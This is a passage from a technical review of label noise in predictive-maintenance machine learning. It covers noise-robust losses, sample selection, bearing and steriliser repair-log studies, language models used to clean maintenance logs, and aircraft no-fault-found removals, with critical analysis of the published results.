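
The matrix is also hard to estimate from small datasets. With ten bearing conditions, it has 90 independent entries, nine for each condition, and a rare condition may have only a few dozen windows from which to estimate its nine.

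A single matrix cannot correct noise that depends on the features. Suppose the records miss 80% of the windows from early cracks but only 5% of those from late ones, and the dataset has equal numbers of both, so the average miss rate is 42.5%. With a = 0.1, an early-crack window that is certainly faulty has the label "faulty" 20% of the time. The corrected network gives it a score of (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.575 − 0.1), or 21%, so a 50% threshold still misses it. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) creates this kind of noise for its experiments by giving each example its own row of probabilities. Reversing that process would require estimating a separate row for every window, which is impossible without further assumptions.

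### Penalties with a ceiling

Bounded losses do not require a noise transition matrix. Under cross-entropy, the loss on a label is −log(p), where p is the probability the network gives that label. This loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can dominate training. The simplest bounded loss is 1 − p, which equals the mean absolute error up to a constant factor.

Some algebra shows why this penalty resists wrong labels. Take two classes with the same noise rate η, and let p be the probability that the network gives to the true class. The average penalty is (1 − η)(1 − p) + ηp, which equals (1 − 2η)(1 − p) + η. As long as η is below one half, this is smallest for exactly the network that would be best on clean labels. Unfortunately, as *BPT-PLR* notes, the mean absolute error makes training harder and can reduce performance. Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise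 between the two penalties:

penalty = (1 − p^q) / q

As q approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p. For p = 0.01 and q = 0.7, the penalty is 1.37, compared with 4.61 under cross-entropy. Its ceiling is 1/q, or 1.43. The force with which a label changes the weights is p^q times its force under cross-entropy:

| Probability given to the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy (q = 0.7) | Relative force on the weights |
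|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 93% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.55 | 62% |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.14 | 20% |
| 1% | 4.61 | 1.37 | 4% |

A bounded loss removes nearly all the influence of labels that contradict what the network has already learnt, while leaving other labels almost all of theirs. This is a drawback at the start of training, when the network has learnt nothing and gives correct labels low probabilities too. *A Unified Label Noise-Tolerant Framework of Deep Learning-Based Fault Diagnosis* (2024) uses a bounded loss to diagnose faults in high-speed train components, and adds a special procedure for the early stage to reduce the risk that training fails then.

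*Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement for Label Noise Learning* (2025) compares the two penalties on photographs in 100 classes. With 40% of the labels replaced at random, accuracy was 48% with cross-entropy and 62% with generalised cross-entropy, a gain of about 14 points. With 40% wrong in an asymmetric pattern, accuracy was 43% and 47%, a gain of about 4 points.

A ceiling on the penalty causes a further problem for monitoring. If 30 of 100 identical windows are labelled "faulty", a well-fitted detector trained with cross-entropy gives them a score of 30%. Setting the derivative of the generalised penalty to zero shows that the odds of its optimal score are the odds of the label share raised to the power 1/(1 − q). With q = 0.7, the score falls from 30% to 5.6%. The penalty pushes the score towards the majority label, as if the minority labels were probably mistakes.

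That is right if most labels of every kind of window are correct, but it does harm when mechanics log cracks late. The early-crack windows that scored 14% in the example of the bearing and the rattling start-ups would now score about 0.25%, although 70% of them are faulty. The windows' ranking by score doesn't change, so a lower threshold could in principle recover them, but it would have to separate scores very close to zero.

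### Discarding and relabelling suspect windows

Sample selection leaves the penalty alone and keeps doubtful labels out of the training. Its best-known form is co-teaching, in which two networks of the same design start from different random weights and choose each other's training data. Training handles the windows in batches, for example of 128 at a time, and each batch goes through these steps:

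1. Both networks compute the penalty for every window in the batch.
2. Each network ranks the windows and selects those with the lowest penalties. If the expected noise rate is 20%, it selects about 102 of the 128.
3. Each network updates its weights using only the windows that the other one selected.

The share of discarded windows starts at zero and rises to the expected noise rate over the first few epochs. Co-teaching works because windows with wrong labels have a high loss until the network memorises them. A single network that chose its own training data could get stuck in its early mistakes, since it would keep training on the windows whose labels agreed with them. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, which uses co-teaching to find suspect labels in images, gives this as the reason for using two networks.

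Co-teaching requires the noise rate as an input. On handwritten digits with 45% of the labels wrong, its inventors reported 88% accuracy, compared with 57% for ordinary training, but they used the true noise rate to decide what share of examples to discard. *Stochastic co-teaching for training neural networks with unknown levels of label noise* makes the rejection of examples partly random and uses the same setting for all datasets. It did better than ordinary co-teaching in all but one experiment, and the share of examples it rejects gives a rough estimate of the noise rate.

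Discarding suspect windows also wastes data, since a wrongly labelled vibration recording is still a real recording. DivideMix, which also uses two networks, treats these windows as unlabelled instead. After a short period of ordinary training, it fits two bell curves to the windows' penalties, one for the low penalties and one for the high. If the penalties cluster around 0.2 and 2.5, for example, a window at 2.2 almost certainly belongs to the high group. Windows in the low group keep their labels, and the rest get provisional labels from the average prediction of the two networks. Training then continues on blends of both groups, as in mixup. The method estimates the sizes of the two groups from the data, so nobody has to supply the noise rate.

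If a network has already learned a wrong label, the provisional label it produces will repeat the error. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* measures this by counting how often the replacement for a wrong label is the same wrong label.

Low penalties are also a poor guide to which labels are correct when the wrong labels follow a pattern. *Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement for Label Noise Learning* attributes the weak results of many methods under asymmetric noise to the low penalties of the mislabelled examples, which prevent the methods from telling them from clean ones. If a fleet's records often list ball defects as inner-ring defects, a network trained on them would learn to make the same mistake.

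Several methods for axle-box bearings belong to this group. *A novel fault diagnosis of high-speed train axle box bearings* (2025) uses self-paced learning, which trains on easy examples first and gradually adds harder ones. *Label self-correction intelligent diagnosis method and embedded system for axle box bearings* uses several interacting networks to separate clean labels from wrong ones. It then trains classifiers on the clean part, uses them to correct the rest, and retrains with a weighted penalty. The researchers also built a microprocessor system that runs the diagnosis in real time.

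### A comparison on a gearbox and a chemical plant

In *Label-Noise-Resistant Time-Series Classification With Self-Supervised Label Correction*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested co-teaching and DivideMix against their own relabelling method. They used two datasets, one from a gearbox rig with five conditions and one from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with one normal state and 21 faults.

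The method finds each window's 30 nearest neighbours, measured by the features the network has learnt, and counts how many share its label. From these counts it computes a confidence w between 0 and 1 for each label. The new label is w times the recorded label plus (1 − w) times the network's prediction. If w is 0.1, training mostly follows the prediction.

They used two kinds of noise. Symmetric noise moves a label to any other class at random, and pair-flip noise always moves it to the next class in the list. Accuracy on the chemical plant, averaged over five runs with the same type of network throughout, was:

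| Noise in the training labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix | Neighbour-based relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 50% symmetric | 97.4% | 98.1% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| 70% symmetric | 75.2% | 73.2% | 84.6% | 97.5% |
| 20% pair-flip | 96.0% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 40% pair-flip | 71.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 92.3% |

Ordinary training needs no noise-robust method when 20% or even 50% of the labels are wrong at random. With 22 classes and 70% symmetric noise, the right label is still on 30% of the windows in each class, while every wrong label is on about 3%. With two classes, 70% noise would reverse most of the labels. Noise rates from studies with many classes are therefore a poor guide to how much noise a healthy-or-faulty alarm can tolerate.

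Pair-flip noise is harder because mislabelled examples of a class all get the same wrong label. Neighbour-based relabelling was still the most accurate method at 20% noise, but co-teaching and DivideMix beat it at 40%, at least with this network. The complete method from He and colleagues, which adds a more elaborate network and two extra training penalties, reached 97.6% at 40% noise. On the gearbox, ordinary training was 99.3% accurate even with 40% pair-flip noise, leaving little room for improvement.

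How they cut the data probably explains some of these high figures. For the chemical plant, each window has 50 time steps and begins one step after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 49 steps. He and colleagues cut the windows first and then split them 8:2 into training and test sets. Unless the split followed time order, nearly every test window has an almost identical window in the training set. The overlap also makes random errors easy to find. A window with a flipped label has dozens of near-copies, most of which have labels from independent draws, so a vote among them recovers the correct label.

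### A study with wrong labels and rare faults

Bearing studies seldom include both wrong labels and rare faults. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included both in *A Safe-Domain Generative Adversarial Network with Swin Transformer*. They trained on 300 healthy CWRU windows and only 30, 15 or 10 windows for each of nine fault types, giving ratios of 1:10, 1:20 and 1:30. About 20% of the windows in each fault class really belonged to other classes.

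They turned each vibration window into a greyscale picture of frequency against time, and dealt with scarcity by manufacturing more faults. A generative adversarial network is a pair of networks in which one produces artificial examples and the other learns to tell them from real ones, until it no longer can. Trained on mislabelled windows, it would produce more of them, so Lai and colleagues filter its training data:

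1. Find the three nearest neighbours of each window. If any of them has a different label, the window is unsafe.
2. Otherwise, pick one of the three at random and look at its own three neighbours. If these all share its label, the original window is safe. If not, it is semi-safe.
3. For each class, train the generator on the safe windows only. If more than half of the class is unsafe or semi-safe, include the semi-safe windows as well.

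In the 1:10 setting, for example, the filter selected 24 of the 30 windows for one fault, and the generator added 270 artificial ones. The test set had 80 windows for each of the ten classes, with correct labels. The best accuracy in five runs, always with the same type of classifier, was:

| Training data | 1:10 | 1:20 | 1:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original windows only | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.4% |
| With artificial faults, no filter | 94.1% | 92.0% | 88.0% |
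| With artificial faults from filtered data | 98.9% | 97.6% | 97.5% |

The scarcity of fault examples lowered accuracy more than the wrong labels did. Adding artificial faults without a filter raised accuracy by 9 to 21 points, and the filter added another 5 to 10. The filter helped more when more labels were wrong. At a ratio of 1:10, raising the share of wrong labels from 20% to 40% lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 88.4% without the filter, and from 98.9% to 97.8% with it.

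The comparison has large gaps. It includes no method designed for wrong labels, such as co-teaching or a bounded loss, which Lai and colleagues leave to future work. It reports the best of five runs, which inflates every figure. The faults together are not very rare, since nine types with 30 windows each make up 47% of the training set.

The label errors also differ from the usual error in maintenance records, which is a missed fault. Lai and colleagues put foreign windows into the fault classes but left the healthy class clean, so no fault is labelled "healthy".

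The test set is also too small to show whether the false alarm rate would be tolerable. A perfect score on 80 healthy windows is compatible with a true false alarm rate of nearly 4%. At that rate, the 9,900 healthy windows in the earlier example would produce around 370 false alarms, compared with 100 real faults.

### When a rare fault looks like a wrong label

The main objection to sample selection, which discards high-loss windows as suspect, is that rare faults produce a high loss just as wrong labels do. If 1,000 windows are all correctly labelled and 20 of them are faulty, a network can do well early in training by giving every window a 2% chance of a fault. Each healthy window then has a loss of −log(0.98), or 0.02, and each faulty one has a loss of −log(0.02), or 3.9. A method that discards the 50 windows with the highest loss removes all 20 faulty windows and 30 healthy ones. The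 network then trains only on healthy windows, so the faulty ones still have the highest loss in the next epoch.

A second network does not prevent this, because the scarcity of faults pushes both networks towards the same answer. Raising the discarded share gradually helps only if the networks learn to recognise the faults before that share has grown. Any faults recorded as "healthy" have a loss of just 0.02 each, so the method would keep them in the training set while removing the correctly labelled faults.

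The same objection has been raised in astronomy, where detectors have to separate real changes in the sky from camera artefacts. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that co-teaching may discard rare but informative examples of real events because their penalties are high. It describes a variant called asymmetric co-teaching, which ranks the examples in each recorded class separately and discards a different share from each.

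In the example with 1,000 windows, discarding 5% of each class would remove one fault instead of 20. However, the right share to discard can differ greatly between classes. In the dataset of 10,000 windows with a = 0.01 and b = 0.2, 99 of the 179 "faulty" labels are wrong, compared with 20 of the 9,821 "healthy" ones. The method should discard 55% of the first group and 0.2% of the second, but these shares can be set only if someone has measured the noise rates.

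Even with the correct shares, ranking by penalty within the fault class removes the windows that look most healthy, which include the faintest real faults as well as the wrong labels. Selection by class keeps the fault class in the training data but may still lose the early warnings, which are the most valuable part.

The astronomy study doesn't establish how well this works for rare faults. One of its training sets has 34,398 examples labelled as real events and 34,423 labelled as artefacts, but 5,195 (15%) of those labelled as artefacts are actually events. The researchers deliberately kept the two labelled classes about equal in size, so this tests unequal noise rates without the scarcity that makes the objection serious.

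Other methods avoid discarding faults. Lai and colleagues use their filter only to choose what the generator learns from, and put all 30 original windows back into the training set. The six mislabelled windows remain, but they make up 2% of the 300 training windows instead of 20% of the original 30. The filter also fails when a fault has three windows or fewer, because no window can then have three neighbours with its own label. All the windows would be unsafe, and the generator would have nothing to learn from.

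Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The application of box graph and feature fusion model*, used a similar method for train wheelset bearings. They removed outliers within each group of signals, then restored the group to its original size with SMOTE, which creates new examples by interpolating between existing ones. They report higher accuracy than ordinary networks when a small number of labels are wrong.

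He and colleagues reverse the logic of co-teaching. After relabelling, they update the network with the 80% of windows that have the highest penalties in each batch. They reason that windows with low penalties probably had correct labels and that the network has little left to learn from them. A correctly labelled rare fault would stay in training under this rule, but relabelling could still make its label less accurate. If there are only a few faults of its kind, most of its 30 neighbours will be healthy and its confidence w will be low. With 20 such faults in the dataset, at least 11 of the 30 neighbours must be something else.

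Softening labels is a milder option. Li, He and colleagues lower the confidence of labels that look wrong and train the part of the network that extracts features separately from the part that classifies. On two imbalanced datasets with noisy labels, their method's average accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher than that of the best existing methods. The gain is modest, and accuracy on the rarest faults could have fallen even though the average rose.

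### From test rigs to the field

Researchers corrupt labels artificially because, according to He and colleagues, collecting large datasets with precisely quantified real noise is practically infeasible. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes asymmetric and feature-dependent noise as more realistic than symmetric noise.

A maintenance record usually applies to a whole bearing or a whole period, whereas the experiments flip the label of one window at a time. Imagine ten bearings with 100 windows each and a noise rate of 10%. If the errors are random, each bearing has about 90 correct labels, and any method that compares a window with its neighbours will find the ten wrong ones. If a clerk has mixed up one record, all 100 windows of one bearing have the same wrong label and the other nine bearings are labelled correctly. Neighbour counts, low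 penalties and the votes of two networks would all tend to confirm the error, and only the bearing's resemblance to other bearings could reveal it.

Test sets in this field often add to the problem through data leakage. In bearing studies, this usually means that windows from the same physical bearing appear in both the training and the test set, so the network can learn to recognise the individual bearing instead of the fault. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) cite a review of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024, only six of which split the data rigorously. They also found leakage in most of the 18 papers from 2025 that they checked. When other researchers split the data by bearing, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 40–60%.

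A stricter split also leaves fewer bearings for training, which could lower accuracy by itself. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set, from bearings the model had seen to bearings it had not. Performance still dropped. They also found that the number of bearings in the training set matters a great deal. This is a weakness of CWRU, where all the healthy data come from a single bearing configuration.

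Leakage and random label noise together make a method look better than it is. If a network recognises a bearing by its individual sound and 60% of that bearing's labels are correct, the majority label is right for every one of its test windows. The method then scores well by voting among recordings of the same bearing, which it cannot do in service, where the bearings were not in its training data.

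Lai and colleagues' results have this weakness. They used CWRU recordings at a single speed, so the ten classes correspond to about ten individual bearings. Their second dataset is real operating data from an oxygen compressor at a copper smelter, and their method scored 100% on it. But their test set contained all 400 windows for each fault type, including the ones they had trained on. The test windows they hadn't trained on came from the same compressor bearing position.

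The bounded-loss framework for high-speed trains comes closer to the conditions of use, because its developers report a field test on a train component. A convincing trial of any of these methods would have to corrupt the labels of whole bearings and test on other bearings. Paderborn's 32 bearings allow this on a small scale, but a wrong label on just one bearing mislabels about 3% of the set, and only 14 bearings have real damage, which is very few for measuring a miss rate.

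Annotators could also keep some of the noise out of the records. *Partial Label Learning for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an annotator who hesitates between two faults records both. The network is then penalised heavily only if it gives low probability to every candidate. If it gives 60% to an inner-ring defect and 30% to a ball defect, and the record lists both, the penalty is −log(1 − 0.4 × 0.7), or 0.33. If the record listed only the ball defect, the penalty would be 1.20.

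They tested this on three public bearing datasets, adding each wrong class to the list of candidates with a probability of 50%, and reached 98.0 to 99.6% accuracy. When they also added strong random noise to the vibration signals, accuracy fell to between 74 and 82%. The method requires the true condition to be on the list. If a mechanic finds a crack after six weeks, the list for those weeks would have to be "healthy or faulty", which in a two-class detector is the same as leaving them unlabelled.

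## Hospital sterilisers labelled from repair logs

In the bearing experiments, researchers flipped the labels of single windows. A mistake in a repair log mislabels more data, because one entry sets the labels for weeks of sensor readings.

A steriliser is a pressure chamber for surgical instruments that removes air and humidity at low pressure and then kills micro-organisms with heat. A hospital without sterile instruments has to stop most of its daily work. In *Filtering Misleading Repair Log Labels to Improve Predictive Maintenance Models* (2022), del Moral, Nowaczyk and Pashami tried to predict breakdowns for the manufacturer Getinge from its existing data, which consisted of two years of readings from 67 machines in several countries and a service log with 275 maintenance events in which technicians replaced parts.

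### How a log entry becomes 150 labels

A steriliser typically runs 5 to 10 cycles a day. The researchers worked with Getinge's experts to describe each cycle by 86 numbers derived from the pressures and temperatures in the chamber. Chambers differ in size and hospitals use them differently, so the model uses changes in these numbers instead of their levels. Each change is the number's average over the last 100 cycles minus its average over the 100 before.

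The method labels the 75 cycles before a replacement recorded in the repair log "alarm" and the 75 before those "safe". At five cycles a day, each block lasts 15 days, about the time it takes to schedule a repair. The method uses no other data as healthy examples, because a period without log entries does not prove that the machine was sound.

An entry gives correct labels only if the replaced part was faulty, the fault showed in the data, and it would have led to a breakdown. Del Moral and colleagues list many ways in which this fails:

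| What happened | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|
| Someone dates the replacement 75 cycles too late | The "alarm" cycles come from the repaired machine and the "safe" cycles from the run-up to the repair, so all 150 labels are reversed |
| A technician replaces a sound part as a precaution | 75 healthy cycles get the label "alarm" |
| A technician replaces the wrong part | The fault continues, and a later entry may label some of its cycles "safe" |
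| A technician replaces several parts at once | Nobody knows which part caused the symptoms, or whether there were several faults |
| Hospital staff or another company make a repair and don't log it | A real fault gets no "alarm" labels |
| The fault began 200 cycles before the replacement | All 75 "safe" cycles are faulty |
| The fault began 10 cycles before the replacement | 65 of the 75 "alarm" cycles are healthy |

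A wrong diagnosis can even give the same cycle both labels. Suppose a technician replaces a valve, the fault persists, and a colleague replaces the right part 100 cycles later. The "safe" block of the later entry then runs from 50 cycles before the first visit to 25 cycles after it, but the earlier entry labelled the 50 cycles before that visit "alarm".

*The Accuracy Cost of Weakness* (2025), a theoretical study of labelling by fixed time segments, distinguishes errors about whether an event happened from errors caused by misplaced segment boundaries. In repair logs, precautionary replacements cause the first kind of error, while late dates and unknown onsets cause boundary errors, which researchers have studied much less.

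As with the mixed-up bearing record, comparing neighbouring cycles cannot reveal these mistakes. The 34 replacements in the first half-year yield 5,100 labelled cycles, but those labels depend on only 34 separate log entries. The averaging makes neighbouring cycles even more alike. The model computes each cycle's features from 200 cycles, and even the last "alarm" cycle and the last "safe" cycle have 125 of these in common.

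### Keeping the replacements that predict each other

Del Moral and colleagues therefore keep or discard whole replacements. They reason that the same fault should leave similar traces each time it occurs. If a model trained on the weeks before some replacements can recognise the weeks before another one, the same kind of fault probably caused them all. The method scores a candidate group of replacements like this:

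1. Leave one replacement out and train a classifier on the labelled cycles of the others.
2. Score the 150 cycles of the omitted replacement and compute the AUROC for "alarm" against "safe".
3. Repeat this for every replacement in the group.
4. Add 1 point for each replacement with an AUROC above 90%, and subtract 1/3 of a point for each of the others.

The aim is to find the group with the most points. The 34 replacements can form about 17 billion groups, too many to try them all, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 50 candidate groups, combines good ones, makes random changes, and stops after ten rounds without improvement.

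The rule can keep many replacements that fail its central test, the 90% mark. A replacement that cannot be predicted from the others lowers the score by 1/3 of a point, but keeping it still raises the total if its data push another replacement over the mark, which adds 4/3. In the first half-year, the search kept 17 of the 34 replacements, and more than half of those failed the test. Only 7 passed, for a score of 7 − 10/3, or 3.7 points.

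Smoothing the data makes the 90% mark, which Del Moral and colleagues call very restrictive, easier to reach. If a classifier's score rises steadily over the 150 cycles, the AUROC is 100%, and if it falls steadily, the AUROC is 0%. Slow drifts are common in averaged data, so a replacement could pass largely by luck. The researchers acknowledge that the weather, the water temperature and changes in use can cause trends unrelated to faults.

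### Adding false alarms as "safe" examples

To weed out such trends, the researchers split the two years into four half-years. They run a model trained on one period on the next and collect its false alarms, meaning alarms with no replacement in the following 100 cycles. They label the 150 cycles before each false alarm "safe" and run the search again on the replacements and false alarms together. Each false alarm in the group adds 1/10 of a point if the classifier does not mistake it for a fault.

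The bonus is small because some alarms counted as false were probably correct. Certain machines have far fewer logged replacements than others, and del Moral and colleagues suspect that this is due to missing entries rather than better machines. The search can therefore leave out any alarm counted as false that doesn't fit.

The published scoring rule also uses AUROC for false alarms, but AUROC is undefined when all the cycles have the same label, and the paper does not explain how it handles this case.

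The search also seems to have stopped too early. After the false alarms from the second half-year were added, it returned 18 replacements, of which 5 passed 90%, and 25 false alarms. Together these score at most 5 − 13/3 + 2.5, or 3.2 points. The 17 replacements from the original search would have scored 3.7 without any false alarms. In the larger experiment, the comparison is 12.1 points against 17. Fifty candidate groups may be too few for a search over 110 or 151 events.

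### Two comparisons

In the test, the system raises an alarm after three "alarm" predictions. The alarm is correct if a replacement follows within 75 cycles, early if one follows 75 to 100 cycles later, and false otherwise. After a false alarm, the system pauses for 25 cycles. A replacement with no alarm before it counts as missed. None of the models produced an early alarm.

| Training data | Test period | Replacements predicted | False alarms | Share of alarms that were correct |
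|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered replacements from half-year 1 | Half-years 3 and 4 | 24 of 94 | 76 | 24% |
| The same, with false alarms from half-year 2 | Half-years 3 and 4 | 30 of 94 | 67 | 31% |
| Filtered replacements from half-years 1 and 2 | Half-year 4 | 7 of 47 | 53 | 12% |
| The same, with false alarms from half-year 3 | Half-year 4 | 12 of 47 | 47 | 20% |

Adding false alarms improved both figures in both comparisons. The models had also learnt something about the machines, because they did better than random alarms would. With 94 replacements a year across 67 machines, a random alarm would come 15 days or less before a replacement only about 6% of the time. Part of the models' advantage could still come from a few machines with many replacements.

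Neither comparison tests Del Moral and colleagues' claim that their experiments demonstrate the benefit of filtering misleading labels, because every model in the table was trained on a filtered log. Training a model on all 34 or all 98 replacements would have taken little extra work, and without one nobody can tell whether the filter helped. The models with false alarms also had half a year of newer data than the models they were compared with. A fairer comparison would have used the filter alone, run again on the log up to the same date.

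Training on more log data did not obviously help either. The filter trained on one half-year of logs predicted 26% of the replacements in its test period, and the filter trained on two half-years predicted 15%, although the test periods differ.

Two of the counts also look odd. The paper gives 76 as both the number of false alarms used in training from half-year 2 and the number in the test on half-years 3 and 4. The same happens with 53 in the other experiment. One repetition could be chance, but two suggest a copying error. The replacements in the experiments add up to 192 instead of 275, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Some events may have been left out because they had too little data before them.

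The test labels come from the same log. If a technician replaced a sound pump as a precaution, a model that raised no alarm is scored as missing a failure. If hospital staff fixed a real leak without logging it, a model that detected the leak is scored as raising a false alarm. Del Moral and colleagues expect a number of such cases, and note that the share of replacements their models predict is close to the share that passed the 90% mark in training, about a quarter. This could equally mean that three out of four log entries are useless for prediction or that the model is weak, and only verified labels could show which.

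### What the filter throws away

The method assumes, as its authors acknowledge, that the machines have one type of fault, but a steriliser has many. Suppose a log contains 20 replacements for a failing vacuum pump and 3 for a leaking door seal. Each pump replacement can be predicted from the other 19, but each seal replacement can be predicted only from the other 2, so the seal replacements look like errors in the log. A replacement for a fault that occurred only once can never pass the method's check, because no other replacement resembles it. Sample selection has the same problem with rare faults, but here it affects whole events.

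Del Moral's doctoral thesis arranges faults in a hierarchy to deal with their variety. Halmstad University (2022) reported that the right hierarchy lets models predict some kinds of error that they otherwise could not.

The filter discards entries for faults that the sensors do not yet show, just as it discards those for precautionary replacements on healthy machines. Losing the fault entries is worse, because those machines were about to break down. This may be acceptable to a company that wants to plan service visits, since it could not have predicted those breakdowns anyway. But it would be a mistake to treat the discarded entries as healthy, or to test a detector only on the entries that remain. The steriliser study avoids the second mistake by counting every logged replacement in the test.

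### Checking an entry against other evidence

Some operators have more than one record of each failure. *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (Poland, Ravi and Helian, 2026) covers 72 production machines in nine factories. The researchers accepted a failure only if two of three sources supported it: the operator's log, the fault codes from the machine's controller, and the maintenance record. Experts decided the ambiguous cases. The researchers did not count planned maintenance as a failure when the schedule was available, and they dropped the data between a failure and the return to normal operation.

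If each of the three sources wrongly recorded a failure in 10% of cases, independently of the others, at least two would do so in about 3% of cases. Real sources are less independent, since a technician may copy the controller's code into the maintenance record. The two-of-three rule can also label failures as normal operation when only one source recorded them. On 15 machines held back for testing, the model had 82% precision and 80% recall for failures within 30 days. The test labels came from the same rule, and Poland and colleagues did not measure how well their reviewers agreed.

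A test after each repair gives better evidence. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google runs stress tests on a broken data-centre machine, repairs it, and tests it again until it passes. The log therefore records whether a repair worked, unlike the steriliser log.

If a technician reseats three components and the next test passes, the training rule credits all three, so it still doesn't identify which part was at fault. Some log entries also record the wrong action, and a few lucky or mistaken entries can make a rare action seem very effective. Wen and colleagues reduce this problem by considering only actions that technicians have chosen reasonably often in similar situations.

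In a live trial, the system cut average repair time by 16% on one of Google's chip platforms and by 18% on machines with Nvidia H100 chips, compared with hand-written rules. But the version in the trial learned to identify faulty parts from expert labels, which take many months to collect for each platform. The trial therefore does not prove that a repair log is enough to train such a system, even if a test follows every entry.

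Another option is to leave the labels in the doubtful period undecided. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) treats every log line near a suspected computer failure as unknown. Its model trains with these lines provisionally labelled "abnormal", but has to learn that those also common in normal operation are normal. This relies on the data outside the suspect periods being mostly normal, which isn't guaranteed for the steriliser log because whole repairs may be missing from it.

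### Language models that clean the log

Many log entries contain text that would help to sort them. In *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, Zhou and Patel (2026) used a language model to assign 137 standard codes to uncategorised work orders for industrial chillers. For a steriliser log, the most useful distinction would be between precautionary replacements and repairs of real failures.

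In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose the affected system, type of maintenance, action and failure mode for 16,316 work orders from 280 wind turbines. The model changed the type of maintenance in about a quarter of the records, mostly from "corrective" to another type, such as preventive work or inspection. The job cost $369 and took under seven hours.

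The first author then checked 800 records against their text:

| Field | Labels approved |
|---|---|
| Affected system | 94.8% |
| Type of maintenance | 87.3% |
| Action | 85.6% |
| Failure mode | 77.5% |

The average approval rate for the type of maintenance combines very different rates. The checker approved 99% of the labels that the model had left unchanged, under a lenient rule that rejected a label only if the text contradicted it. Where the model had replaced one named type with another, he approved only 65%. If that rate holds for all 3,541 such changes, about 1,240 of the new labels are wrong or unsupported, even though the workflow accepted only answers that the model rated as highly confident.

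Approval also means only that the text supports the label. Malyi and colleagues point out that a replacement alone does not establish the part's condition, so a failure-mode label needs other evidence of it.

The type of maintenance is hard for everyone to label. In an earlier test, *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely each of eleven language models agreed with GPT-5 on more than 400 turbine logs, since there were no expert-verified labels. The closest model scored 0.89 out of 1 for the kind of problem and 0.77 for the type of maintenance. The paper cites a case in which two expert organisations labelled the same records and got failure rates that differed by over 300% for some subsystems. It recommends that a person confirm the model's suggestions.

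In *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance*, Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues (2025) could measure accuracy exactly because they generated the log themselves. They simulated a fleet of 210 vehicles with one repair each, and inserted six kinds of error that they had found in a Colombian company's records. An agent, a language model that can use tools, received one record at a time. It could query the list of vehicles, the repair catalogue and the daily odometer readings, and then had to accept the record, reject it or correct one field. It saw no examples of errors beforehand.

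The table gives the share of records that three of the six models handled correctly, including the right correction where one was needed:

| Record | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b | Nemotron-nano-9b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Test entry, not a repair | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| Vehicle from another fleet | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| Missing field | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| Typo or invalid value | 84% | 81% | 21% |
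| Wrong kind of vehicle identifier | 28% | 9% | 0% |
| Wrong end date | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models did well when the mistake was visible in the record or a simple look-up exposed it. None of the six corrected any of the wrong end dates, although the correct dates could be worked out from the odometer data, since a vehicle doesn't move while it is in the workshop. They nearly always accepted these records as clean. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Dimidov and colleagues suggest giving the agent a tool that checks dates for consistency, or using fixed rules for the dates and the language model only for the text.

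Two of the six models wrongly changed or rejected 7.3% of the clean records. Only one record in seven was clean in the test log, because it had equal numbers of each error type, but most entries in a real log may be clean. In a log of 10,000 entries with 500 errors, either model would wrongly change or reject about 690 good entries at that rate, which is more than the number of errors.

When labels are built from time windows, dates matter most. A date logged 75 cycles late reverses all 150 steriliser labels, while a typo in a part's name changes none of them. A fixed rule might catch some wrong dates without a language model, by comparing the logged date with the days on which the steriliser ran no cycles.

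## Aircraft parts removed without a confirmed fault

When a technician replaces a steriliser part, the log doesn't show whether the part was broken. Aircraft mechanics often send removed units to a workshop, where specialists test them. Many of these tests end in "no fault found", meaning that a unit removed as suspect works on the bench. This casts doubt on the recorded failure, but the bench test can also be wrong.

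### Reasons for removing a part

Many removals have nothing to do with a suspected fault. *Lessons Learned from Aircraft Component Failure Prediction using Full Flight Sensor Data* (Wang, Puigh and colleagues at Boeing, 2023) lists scheduled removals, upgrades, cleaning, swaps and "robbery", in which mechanics take a working part from one aircraft to get another flying. A rule that labels the flights before every removal "faulty" would be wrong in all these cases.

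Mechanics sometimes remove sound parts when they suspect a fault. For *A research study of no fault found (NFF) in the Royal Air Force*, Hockley and Lacey (2017) interviewed more than 70 maintainers from seven fleets, including fast jets, helicopters and large aircraft. Most fleets were short of the right spares, so mechanics sometimes changed whichever parts they had in stock. They also often changed several line-replaceable units (boxes that a mechanic can swap at the aircraft) at once, because this was quicker than working out which one had failed. If only one of three replaced units was faulty, the log contains three replacements for one failure.

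Parts orders contain the same error. When mechanics change parts because they are available, the stores see high turnover and order more of them, while the part that was needed stays out of stock. A failure count based on parts consumption would overstate failures of the available parts and understate failures of the needed part.

### How often nobody finds a fault

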